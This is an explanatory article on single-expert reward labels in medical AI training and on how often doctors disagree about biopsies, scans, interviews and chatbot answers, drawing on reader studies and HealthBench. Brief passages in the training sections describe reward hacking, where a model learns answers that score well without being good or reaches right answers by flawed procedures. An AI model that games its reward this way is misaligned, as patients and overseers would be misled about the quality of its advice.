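# Disagreement between medical experts and the reliability of single-expert reward labels

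## How an expert's judgement becomes a reward

Medical specialists who examine the same case often reach different conclusions. Two radiologists may read a scan differently, two pathologists may grade a biopsy differently, and two physicians may disagree about whether a chatbot gave a patient safe advice. Developers of medical AI systems collect such judgements from experts or medical records and convert them into numbers that a model learns to increase during training. A judgement used this way is called a reward label. Many datasets contain only one expert's judgement of each case, called a single-expert label, so the data don't show whether another expert would have agreed. How far developers can rely on these labels depends on how often experts disagree and how that disagreement affects training.

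### From a doctor's choice to a trained model

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs this morning. The chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance. Answer B lists several possible causes, including muscle strain, and suggests an appointment if the tightness lasts. A physician reads both and picks A. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The basic record doesn't include the physician's reason for the choice or how close the physician thought it was.

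*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather many comparisons like the physician's and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they have the language model write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The physician does not see the new answers, so any error the reward model learned from her choices can affect all of them. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves far from its starting point, because optimizing too heavily for the score produces answers that score well without being good.

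The standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

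Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})$ over all comparisons. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the physician's choice of A adds 0.31 to this loss. If she had picked B, the same rewards would have added 1.31, and training would have pushed A's reward down and B's up. The loss is the same whether she chose hastily or carefully.

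The formula can represent disagreement. If 70 of 100 physicians would choose A, and the dataset held all their choices, the best-fitting lead would be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which reproduces the 70%. One physician's choice doesn't show how many others would agree. If the model were fitted to that choice alone, the best fit would make the chosen answer's lead as large as possible, and only the other comparisons in the dataset limit it. A reward model trained on single-expert labels therefore has to infer the degree of disagreement from similar cases, where physicians may have chosen differently.

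Medical developers have added steps between the expert's judgement and the reward. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 7,034 medical comparisons from public data labelled by ordinary users. Three physicians relabelled each comparison. They were unanimous on only 55.2% of them, so the majority choice became the label. A language model then drafted a list of criteria to fit the majority's choice, one physician corrected the list, and another checked the corrections. Training rewarded answers that met the criteria.

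### Rubric scores and reference diagnoses

A list of such criteria is a rubric, and a score on a rubric is another common form of reward label. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes medical training in which a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard way to compute the score. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Ignoring signs, the reward is the total weight of the positive criteria met and the negative criteria avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

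For the man with the tight chest, a rubric might give 5 points for urging emergency care now, 3 for naming warning signs such as breathlessness, and −4 for blaming a muscle without an examination. An answer that does the first two and avoids the third, which counts as earning 4 points, scores 12/12, for a reward of 1. If another physician thinks the advice to call an ambulance was too vague to count, the same answer scores 7/12, or 0.58, so one yes-or-no judgement lowers the reward by about two fifths.

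Physicians sometimes make these yes-or-no judgements themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of them, made by 186 physicians for OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests chatbots on health conversations. During training, a language model usually marks the responses, because a training run needs far more marks than physicians could supply. The expert then influences the reward by choosing the criteria and their weights.

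In the third form of reward label, the developer stores a reference diagnosis for each case and rewards the model for naming it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, used 16,000 such cases to train a medical model that Alibaba offers to the public. Their program compared codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and a second model handled synonyms and incomplete labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a graded version, which gives the highest reward when the reference diagnosis is first in the model's list. Developers can combine several forms in one system, as QuarkMed's did by also training a Bradley-Terry reward model on annotators' preferences.

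In most records, the reference diagnosis is itself a doctor's opinion. A reward for matching it looks more objective than a preference because a program can check the match, but the program checks only that the two diagnoses agree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) also cautions that a checker that scores only the final action can reward a model that reached the right answer by a procedure that would fail on a slightly different patient.

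### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and bias as the error that the judges share. Cardiologists in a hospital show bias if they all overestimate the risk of a heart attack, and noise if some overestimate it and others underestimate it.

Level noise is the stable difference between experts in how strict they are overall. One emergency physician might send 40% of her chest-pain patients for heart tests while a colleague with similar patients sends 20%.

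Pattern noise consists of stable differences in how experts judge particular kinds of case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and has since referred every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. He may refer other patients no more often than his colleagues do.

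Occasion noise is the variation in one expert's judgements of the same case at different times. A doctor running late at the end of a clinic might tell a patient the pain is a muscle strain, when on a quieter morning he would have ordered tests.

Level noise and pattern noise together make up an expert's idiosyncrasy, the part of the deviation from colleagues that would recur if the expert judged the case again. How much of it reaches the reward model depends on the form of the reward label. A physician who marks every answer two points too low still ranks answer A above answer B, so her strictness affects rubric scores but not comparisons, just as adding a constant to every reward leaves Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Pattern noise affects both. A physician who dislikes advice to call an ambulance for chest pain will consistently prefer answer B. This limits how much comparisons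 help, since Sibony and Sunstein, in a summary of their book, call pattern noise the largest source of noise in many cases.

There is little evidence on the mix of noise types in medicine. Dlugos and colleagues searched only PubMed and found 14 studies that fitted their criteria. They classed eight as showing level noise and seven as showing pattern noise, which in their scheme includes occasion noise (three studies). None of the 14 studies discussed noise by name, so the reviewers assigned the categories themselves, and some assignments are open to question. For example, they classed intensive-care physicians' tendency to order many interventions whatever the case as stable pattern noise, although it is level noise by the review's own definitions. Their search terms, "noise" and "random variability", would also miss much of the older research on agreement between doctors. The counts are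 therefore weak evidence about which kind of noise is most common.

### One expert for the whole dataset, or one for each case

In a "single-expert" dataset, either the same expert labels every case, or a developer recruits a pool of experts and sends each case to one of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a pool of about 40 contractors hired by the company. To limit cost, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

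When one expert labels every case, his idiosyncrasies recur throughout the dataset. If the doctor who worries about farmers labels 10,000 cases, his labels will recommend an angiogram for every farmer, and a reward model trained on them cannot distinguish this habit from a medical rule. More labels from him only reinforce the pattern. His occasion noise, however, pushes some labels up and others down, so the reward model can average much of it away over similar cases.

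In a pool of 50 doctors who take cases at random, he labels about one farmer in 50. The other farmers go to colleagues who lack his habit, so his labels look like scattered errors. To see the effect on level noise, suppose doctors differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. One doctor's labels will typically average about 1 point too high or too low, whether the dataset has 100 cases or 10,000. With 50 doctors taking equal shares, the typical error of the average falls to 1/√50, or 0.14 points, but errors that all 50 share do not shrink.

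The pool's advantage depends on how the developer assigns the cases. If one cardiologist receives every heart question, the dataset has only one labeller for heart questions. The average that the reward model learns also depends on how many pairs each physician labels, so a physician who labels three times as many as a colleague has roughly three times the influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral human preference, because the score reflects how the developer sampled the comparisons and which formula combined them.

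A reward model's errors are also harder to see when one expert supplies all the labels than when a pool of experts does. One expert's labels tend to be consistent with each other, so the model can look accurate on his held-out labels while reproducing his habits. Experts in a pool contradict each other more, which lowers the model's measured accuracy even where it has correctly learned their average opinion. A developer who compared the two models on accuracy alone could easily choose the worse one.

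### Measuring agreement

Developers can measure how much experts disagree only if at least two experts judge the same case. They often skip this step or don't report the result. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, most of which gave no agreement statistic in their methods sections.

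The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of cases to which two experts give the same label. Subtracting it from 100% gives the pairwise disagreement rate. With more experts, the rate is the share of pairs that disagree. For example, when three physicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the rate for that case is 67%.

Percent agreement can flatter the experts, because two doctors who labelled at random would still agree sometimes. Kappa corrects for this:

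$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each doctor uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can be used with many raters and missing ratings. The counts in the table come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). Here they represent two doctors who mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

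| | Labels balanced | "Safe" common | "Safe" very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors mark "safe" | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| The doctors differ | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Both doctors mark "unsafe" | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, one doctor marks 90 answers safe and the other marks 85. By chance alone, both would say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of answers and both would say "unsafe" on another 1.5%. That leaves only 22 points of possible agreement beyond chance, compared with 50 in the balanced column. The same 15 disagreements therefore take away 15 of 22 points instead of 15 of 50, and kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 although percent agreement is unchanged.

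Statisticians call this a paradox, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different measure, the B-statistic, which stays at 0.82 in the middle column. For reward labels, the low kappa is useful. Of the 20 answers that at least one doctor called unsafe, both doctors called only five unsafe. A model learning to avoid rare dangerous answers would therefore depend on the labels on which the doctors agree least. Kappas are still hard to compare between datasets with different proportions of unsafe answers, so a reader also needs those proportions and the percent agreement.

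For numerical ratings, researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) divides the variance of the scores into a part due to cases, a part due to the raters' overall strictness, and a remainder. If these are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC for agreement is 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 0.50. The ICC for consistency ignores strictness and comes to 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a gap between the two figures is a sign of systematic differences between raters, which *Noise* calls level noise.

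The remainder mixes pattern noise, which is a doctor's particular reaction to a case, with occasion noise, which is random error. Mondal and colleagues note that no calculation can separate the two when each doctor scores each case only once. To measure each one, researchers have to show the same doctor the same case again.

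## How often specialists disagree about the same case

Researchers measure disagreement with reader studies, in which several specialists judge the same slides, scans or patients without seeing each other's answers. Some studies compare the specialists with each other, and others compare each specialist with a reference standard, often the agreed opinion of a few senior experts.

### Breast biopsies

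In 2015, US researchers reported how 115 pathologists from eight states diagnosed breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 slides from a set of 240, with one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally known breast pathologists set the reference standard by reading every slide independently, then meeting to resolve their disagreements.

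The 115 pathologists matched the experts' consensus in 75.3% of their diagnoses. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. On slides that the experts called atypia, the pathologists gave a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time.

The experts also disagreed about these slides. Reading alone, all three gave the same diagnosis for 75% of the cases, and their first opinions on the atypia cases matched their later consensus 80% of the time. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted what happened to patients any better than the participants' diagnoses did. The 48% therefore measures how often a practising pathologist agrees with this panel, which may differ from how often that pathologist is right. In 17 cases, the experts had first disagreed and then settled on a diagnosis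 that differed from the participants' most common one. Overall agreement hardly changed when the researchers used the participants' diagnosis for those cases instead.

The disagreements were spread widely over pathologists and cases, so a small group of careless readers doesn't explain the result. Experience helped a little. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw 20 or more. The pathologists could also partly tell when they were likely to differ from the panel. They agreed with it on 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder.

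### Second readings by the same specialist

At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read their 60 slides again. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time, which was only slightly more often than different pathologists agreed with each other on atypia (43%). For DCIS, pathologists agreed with themselves 84% of the time and with each other 79%. For invasive cancer, the figures were 92% and 89%.

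A pathologist who applied a fixed personal rule would have given nearly the same diagnoses both times, however much she differed from her colleagues. The results therefore suggest that a large part of the disagreement about atypia is occasion noise. Some pathologists may also have changed their criteria over the nine months between readings, and two readings are not enough to distinguish a lasting change from a passing one.

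When radiologists read the same scans twice, their agreement with themselves and with each other varies. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists in the detection of abnormal parenchymal*, four radiologists twice judged whether 65 detailed chest scans were normal. Each changed their answer on 11 to 21 of the scans. Kappa was 0.48 to 0.83 between a radiologist's own two readings and 0.36 to 0.73 between different radiologists. The radiologist who changed the most answers also agreed least with the others, as expected, since random changes in one reader's answers reduce agreement with everyone.

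Doctors' personal habits mattered more in a Brazilian study of spinal fractures. *Agreement on MRI Diagnosis in Compressive Malignant Vertebral Fractures* (dos Santos, Herrero and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which six doctors read the scans of 63 patients twice, about two weeks apart. They labelled each lumbar vertebra as unbroken, broken for a benign reason such as osteoporosis, or broken by cancer. Kappa was 0.80 to 1.00 between each doctor's first and second readings, but 0.62 to 0.77 between different doctors. The doctors may have remembered some scans after two weeks, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

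The reader with a kappa of 1.00 was a second-year radiology resident, who recognised only 36% of the cancerous fractures. The other five doctors recognised 45% to 75% on their first reading. The researchers could check these readings because every patient had a biopsy or at least two years of follow-up. A developer who tested the resident by repeating some cases would have found that the answers were perfectly consistent, but not that the resident had missed most of the cancerous fractures.

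### Other tissue and cell samples

Doctors choose drugs for advanced lung cancer partly by the share of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1. Pathologists estimate the share by eye, and the estimate puts the patient in one of three bands: below 1%, 1% to 49%, or 50% and above. Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm for automated whole‐slide*, had three lung pathologists score 199 consecutive cases from a Dutch hospital's routine work. Any two of them chose the same band 75% of the time. Their estimates differed by only 8 percentage points on average, but a small difference near a cut-off can move a patient into another band. The paper also cites earlier research in which pathologists changed their own PD-L1 assessment in 8% to 10% of cases and an hour of training did not improve agreement.

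Agreement was lower in a Taiwanese survey on diagnosing urine samples, which doctors use to look for bladder cancer. Wang, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Agreement for High-Grade Urothelial Cell Carcinoma in Atypical Urine Cytology*, showed 137 specialists ten cases with abnormal-looking cells and asked them to choose among four diagnoses for each case. On average, 51.2% chose the most popular diagnosis, and kappa was 0.18.

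Participants in the survey also estimated how much of a cell its nucleus fills, a ratio the researchers had measured with software. In one case the true ratio was 0.39, but 80% of the participants put it between 0.5 and 0.7. Their estimates agreed well but were biased upward, and a reader study without an outside measurement would have counted this case as a success.

Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grade groups by how abnormal the tissue looks. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes a study in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees gave 1,700 grades. Compared with an expert consensus, 22.5% of the grades were too low and 7.0% were too high. *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa* (van Wyk, Lal and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite tendency among eight African general pathologists, who graded 36% of cases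 higher than a US specialist in prostate disease did and 18% lower. They gave the same grade as she did in about 46% of cases, and two African pathologists who read the same slide agreed 40% of the time.

Agreement on skin samples is similar. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, cites a study in which agreement averaged 72.4% for glass slides and 69.6% for digital images. The disagreements were mainly about premalignant changes, which, like breast atypia, lie between normal tissue and cancer.

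Some of these differences arise because some specialists are stricter overall than others, which is called level noise. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group*, nine breast pathologists graded the same 425 slides of DCIS as low, intermediate or high grade. Some tended to give lower grades throughout and others higher ones. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* found the same tendency in the routine diagnoses of 4,901 Dutch patients. In one laboratory, the share of cases graded as intermediate ranged from 15% for one pathologist to 77% for another. Chance explains part of that range, because the Dutch pathologists graded different patients, and half of those analysed graded fewer than 16 cases each. It cannot explain the international result, because all nine pathologists graded the same slides.

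### Scans, photographs and interviews

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes how three radiologists checked 1,100 chest X-rays for six abnormalities. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 for nodules (small round spots) to 0.51 for fractures and for an enlarged heart. The researchers found that the radiologists disagreed about fractures mainly because some of them missed subtle ones. For fluid in the lungs, where alpha was 0.23, the radiologists had different thresholds for what counted as abnormal. A radiologist who missed a fracture would probably accept it once a colleague pointed it out, but two radiologists with different thresholds can study the same X-ray together and still disagree.

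CT scans show more detail, but specialists still disagree about how to classify what they see. For *Frequency of imaging phenotypes of pulmonary interstitial fibrosis* (2025), three radiologists and a lung physician sorted 396 cases of lung scarring by pattern, and all four agreed on 59.0% of them. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, two chest radiologists and three trainees read 60 cases with lung nodules and recommended a follow-up for each. Two readers of the same case recommended different follow-ups 39.0% of the time. In about three quarters of these disagreements, both readers had picked the same nodule as the most worrying but differed on its size or type.

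Cancer drug trials have long dealt with such disagreement. Schmid, Raunig and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists and Clinical Trials*, note that the debate over how to interpret medical images goes back to when X-rays were the only kind. Most trials now use rules called RECIST to decide whether a patient's tumours are shrinking, stable or growing. Since 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended that two radiologists read every patient's scans, as *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?* explains. A third radiologist decides when they differ. The five lung cancer trials in *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (2026) employed 17 radiologists, all with at least ten years of experience, and six more to settle disagreements.

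Under these rules, a radiologist first chooses which tumours to measure, and radiologists differ in how many they choose. *Breaking down the RECIST 1.1 double read variability in lung trials* reports on seven radiologists who each read scans from between 106 and 734 patients. Their averages ranged from 1.6 to 2.7 tumours per patient. They did not all read the same patients, but with this many patients, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

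Doctors who treat the patients may also read scans differently from outside reviewers. *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study of 170 people with kidney cancer in which kappa between local (treating hospital) and central (outside) readings was 0.53. Central reviewers found progression in 22.5% of patients and local reviewers in 18.6%. Local measurements of tumour change were more favourable on average. A reward based on labels from treating hospitals would reflect these more favourable readings.

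Eye specialists also have to judge a threshold in retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of babies born early that can cause blindness. Treatment depends largely on whether the blood vessels at the back of the eye look abnormally wide and twisted. In a 2007 study, 22 experts sorted 34 photographs into three levels of this abnormality, and all 22 agreed on four of the photographs. When the researchers reduced the choice to two levels, all 22 agreed on seven.

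Psychiatrists make most diagnoses from interviews, without a slide or scan. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, its current diagnostic manual, in 2013, it tested the new definitions in field trials. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Patients may describe their symptoms differently in a second interview, so these figures include changes in the evidence as well as differences in judgement, unlike figures from studies in which specialists read the same slides.

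### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The table lists results from these studies. The fourth column does not rank the specialties by reliability, because the figures measure different things.

| Task | Readers and cases | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies, US study | 115 pathologists, 240 cases (60 each) | Match with a three-expert consensus | 75.3% overall, 48% for atypia |
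| Breast biopsies, second reading | 49 pathologists, 60 cases each | Match with own first diagnosis | 92% for invasive cancer, 53% for atypia |
| PD-L1 bands, Hondelink and colleagues | 3 pathologists, 199 cases | Match between two readers | 75% |
| Urine samples, Wang and colleagues | 137 specialists, 10 cases | Share choosing the most popular diagnosis | 51.2% |
| Prostate grades, van Wyk and colleagues | 9 pathologists, 129 cases | Match between two readers | 40% to 46% |
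| Lung scarring, *Frequency of imaging phenotypes of pulmonary interstitial fibrosis* | 4 readers, 396 cases | All four match | 59.0% |
| Lung nodule follow-up, *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules* | 5 readers, 60 cases | Match between two readers | 61.0% |
| Spinal fractures, dos Santos and colleagues | 6 readers, 63 patients | Kappa between two readers | 0.62 to 0.77 |
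| Major depression, DSM-5 field trials | 2 clinicians per patient | Kappa between two interviews | 0.28 |

Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as the number of readers grows. In the PD-L1 study, two pathologists agreed on 75% of cases, but all three agreed on only 62% of the same cases. The figure for lung scarring is 59.0%, but about 76% of pairs of readers agreed, nearly the same as in the PD-L1 study. The urine figure overstates how often two readers agree. If 51% of readers choose the most popular diagnosis and the rest choose others, two readers picked at random will agree less than 51% of the time.

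The number of categories matters even more. The pathologists in the African study agreed 94% to 98% of the time on whether a slide contained cancer, but they agreed on the grade of the same slides less than half the time. Statisticians often measure agreement on grades with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three grades counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The African pathologists' weighted kappa with the US specialist was 0.77, despite 46% exact agreement, because most of their disagreements were small. Someone who saw only the 0.77 could easily conclude that the labels were reliable enough for a reward that requires an exact match.

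Specialists also agree more often when they share a set of criteria. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy Performed for Early Stage* compares older studies of borderline breast lesions. In one, the pathologists agreed unanimously on none of the slides. In another, the organisers first taught the pathologists standard criteria, and they agreed unanimously on 58% of the slides. The two studies used different slides, so the teaching may not account for the whole difference.

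Doctors in most reader studies lack information they would normally have. The pathologists in the US breast study knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and could not ask for more slides, special stains or a colleague's opinion. Wang and colleagues showed two photographs per case. These restrictions probably make doctors disagree more than they would in a hospital. Experts who label data for a developer often work under similar restrictions, with a single image and a few lines of text, so the higher rates may be more realistic for their labels. Labels from hospital records come from doctors who knew more about the patient.

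### How the choice of cases changes the rate

Reader studies often include many hard cases, because easy ones reveal little about disagreement. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten biopsies that a local group had already failed to agree on. The US breast study was less extreme, but atypia made up 30% of its cases, compared with 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice.

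In 2016 the US researchers published an estimate that corrected for this. They applied the error rates from their study to the mix of diagnoses among American women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy. With that mix, the expert panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, compared with the original 75.3%. It would confirm about 97% of benign diagnoses and 98% of invasive cancer diagnoses.

For atypia, however, the correction lowered agreement. When a practising pathologist diagnoses atypia, the panel would give a milder diagnosis 53.6% of the time and a more serious one 8.6% of the time. It would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, compared with 48% in the original study.

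Pathologists recognised 48% of the panel's atypia cases, and the panel would accept 38% of the pathologists' atypia diagnoses. The second figure is lower because benign biopsies are so common. Suppose that among 1,000 biopsies, the panel would call 40 atypia and 700 benign. A pathologist who recognises 48% of the 40 finds 19 of them. If she also mistakes 4% of the benign biopsies for atypia, she adds 28 more, and her wrong diagnoses of atypia outnumber her right ones. A developer with single-expert labels has only the pathologist's diagnosis, so the relevant figure for a label of "atypia" is 38%. A developer who looked only at the 92.3% for the whole dataset would miss how often the atypia labels are wrong.

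Doctors also select cases themselves when they ask for a second opinion. In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens sent for a second opinion with a specialist's review. The original pathologists had reported atypical ductal hyperplasia, a common form of atypia, in 74 specimens, and the specialist confirmed it in 31. Percent agreement over all specimens was high, at 90%, but kappa was only 0.44, as often happens with a rare finding.

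Studies of digital pathology report much higher agreement. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* (Azam, Miligy and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared diagnoses from a microscope with diagnoses from a digital image of the same slide. Across 24 studies, the two diagnoses agreed completely 92% of the time, and 98.3% of the time when differences that would not affect treatment were counted as agreement.

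These studies used samples from routine work, which partly explains the high figures. A more important reason is that in 23 of the 25 studies in the review, the same pathologist made both diagnoses, so her personal habits affected both equally and could not cause a disagreement. In some studies she made the second diagnosis only two weeks after the first, and in four there was no gap at all, so she may have remembered the slide. In most studies she also had the clinical information. A newer trial, *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system is comparable to traditional* (2025), found a similar 93.9% agreement between the same reader's microscope and digital diagnoses in 1,592 cases. Results like these show that digital images are an adequate substitute for glass slides, but they give very little information about whether a second pathologist would have chosen the same label.

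Specialists can also disagree often about routine cases. Hondelink and colleagues took their 199 lung cancer cases in order of arrival, and two pathologists disagreed on a quarter of them. Many routine lung cancer cases have PD-L1 levels near a cut-off, whereas most routine breast biopsies are clearly benign.

### Disagreements that would change treatment

Many disagreements make no difference to the patient. Azam and colleagues call a disagreement minor if it would not affect treatment and major if it could. They report 92% complete agreement and 98.3% clinical agreement, which suggests that most of the disagreements were minor. In the studies that gave details, 57% of the major disagreements concerned how abnormal the cells looked or what grade to assign.

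In other tasks, most disagreements matter. The PD-L1 bands guide the choice of drugs, so for patients without a mutation that calls for a different treatment, a change of band can change the treatment offered. In the study of lung nodules, 39.0% of the pairs of readings differed. The researchers classed the effect on the patient's management as major in 27.5% of all pairs and substantial in another 4.8%. A woman whose pathologist mistakes benign tissue for atypia may have years of extra scans and preventive drugs, and one whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have unnecessary surgery or radiation.

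Reviews of patients' actual diagnoses give lower disagreement rates than test sets do. *Pathology re-review as an essential component of breast cancer management* (Kleer, 2010) discusses a Canadian cancer centre that re-examined 93 breast cancer cases from other hospitals. The review changed 10 diagnoses (11%) in ways that mattered moderately or greatly for treatment. All the women already had a cancer diagnosis, so the figure leaves out the benign and atypical biopsies on which pathologists disagree most.

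An exact-match reward does not reflect these differences in importance. If the reference label for a prostate biopsy is grade group 3, a model that answers grade group 2 loses as much reward as one that reports no cancer.

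## How often doctors disagree about an AI's answer

A radiologist who labels a scan has to decide what it shows, but a physician who judges a chatbot's answer also has to decide what a good answer would contain and how cautious it should be. Usually no biopsy or follow-up can settle a disagreement about those last two questions.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed 60,896 yes-or-no physician judgements from HealthBench, covering 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one chatbot answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. In 94.1% of the cases, only two physicians gave a judgement, so most disagreements are ties, and the data do not show which physician held the more common view.

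The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgements. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians' kappa is a little under 0.4. They disagreed least about criteria on expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and most about criteria on asking the user for more information (30.0%). For criteria on emergency referrals, where a mistake could be fatal, the disagreement rate was 25.8%.

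OpenAI's automatic marker for HealthBench, the language model GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This mostly shows that physicians agreed too little for matching them to be a demanding standard. A marker cannot match both physicians when they give opposite answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall strictness, known as level noise, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting every physician's marks for strictness would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

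They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise. This is too high, because their statistical model has no term for the answer itself, and some answers meet a criterion that others fail. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance between judgements of the same case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so by this rough estimate disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation. Nearly all of that disagreement is pattern or occasion noise, but the data cannot be used to separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

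### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately classified some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas used these classifications to compare 8,526 cases. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the question involved no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information that the user could have supplied.

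A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. One physician may fail an answer that gives a general dose without asking for the weight, while another accepts it because the dose is safe for most children. But when there is little evidence about a treatment, both physicians may know this and agree that the answer should mention it.

The finding suggests that developers could reduce disagreement by giving physicians more complete cases. But the criteria themselves may explain part of the difference, because those on asking for more information drew the most disagreement and matter most when information is missing. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

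The researchers also could not reliably predict from the text which cases physicians would dispute. One model used features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, it ranked the disputed case higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. A developer therefore has no easy way to find the disputed answers without asking a second physician.

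### Choosing between two answers

Physicians who compare two answers disagree more often than those who check one answer against a criterion. In the dataset of Lyu and colleagues, three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians judging the same pair disagreed about 30% of the time, compared with 22% in HealthBench.

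However, comparisons are not necessarily less reliable. Most HealthBench answers met their criterion, which made agreement by chance more likely. The kappa in the comparison study was 0.47, slightly higher than the HealthBench figure. With only two options and 70% agreement, kappa would be about 0.40, so the physicians probably had a third option, such as calling a tie. Whether kappa is 0.40 or 0.47, the two kinds of judgement are about equally reliable after correcting for chance agreement.

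The physicians' choices matched the original labels, which came from ordinary users, 60% to 64% of the time. A developer who replaced the users' labels with one physician's would therefore change more than a third of them, and switching to another physician's labels would then change about 30%. The physicians disagreed with the users only slightly more often than they disagreed with each other.

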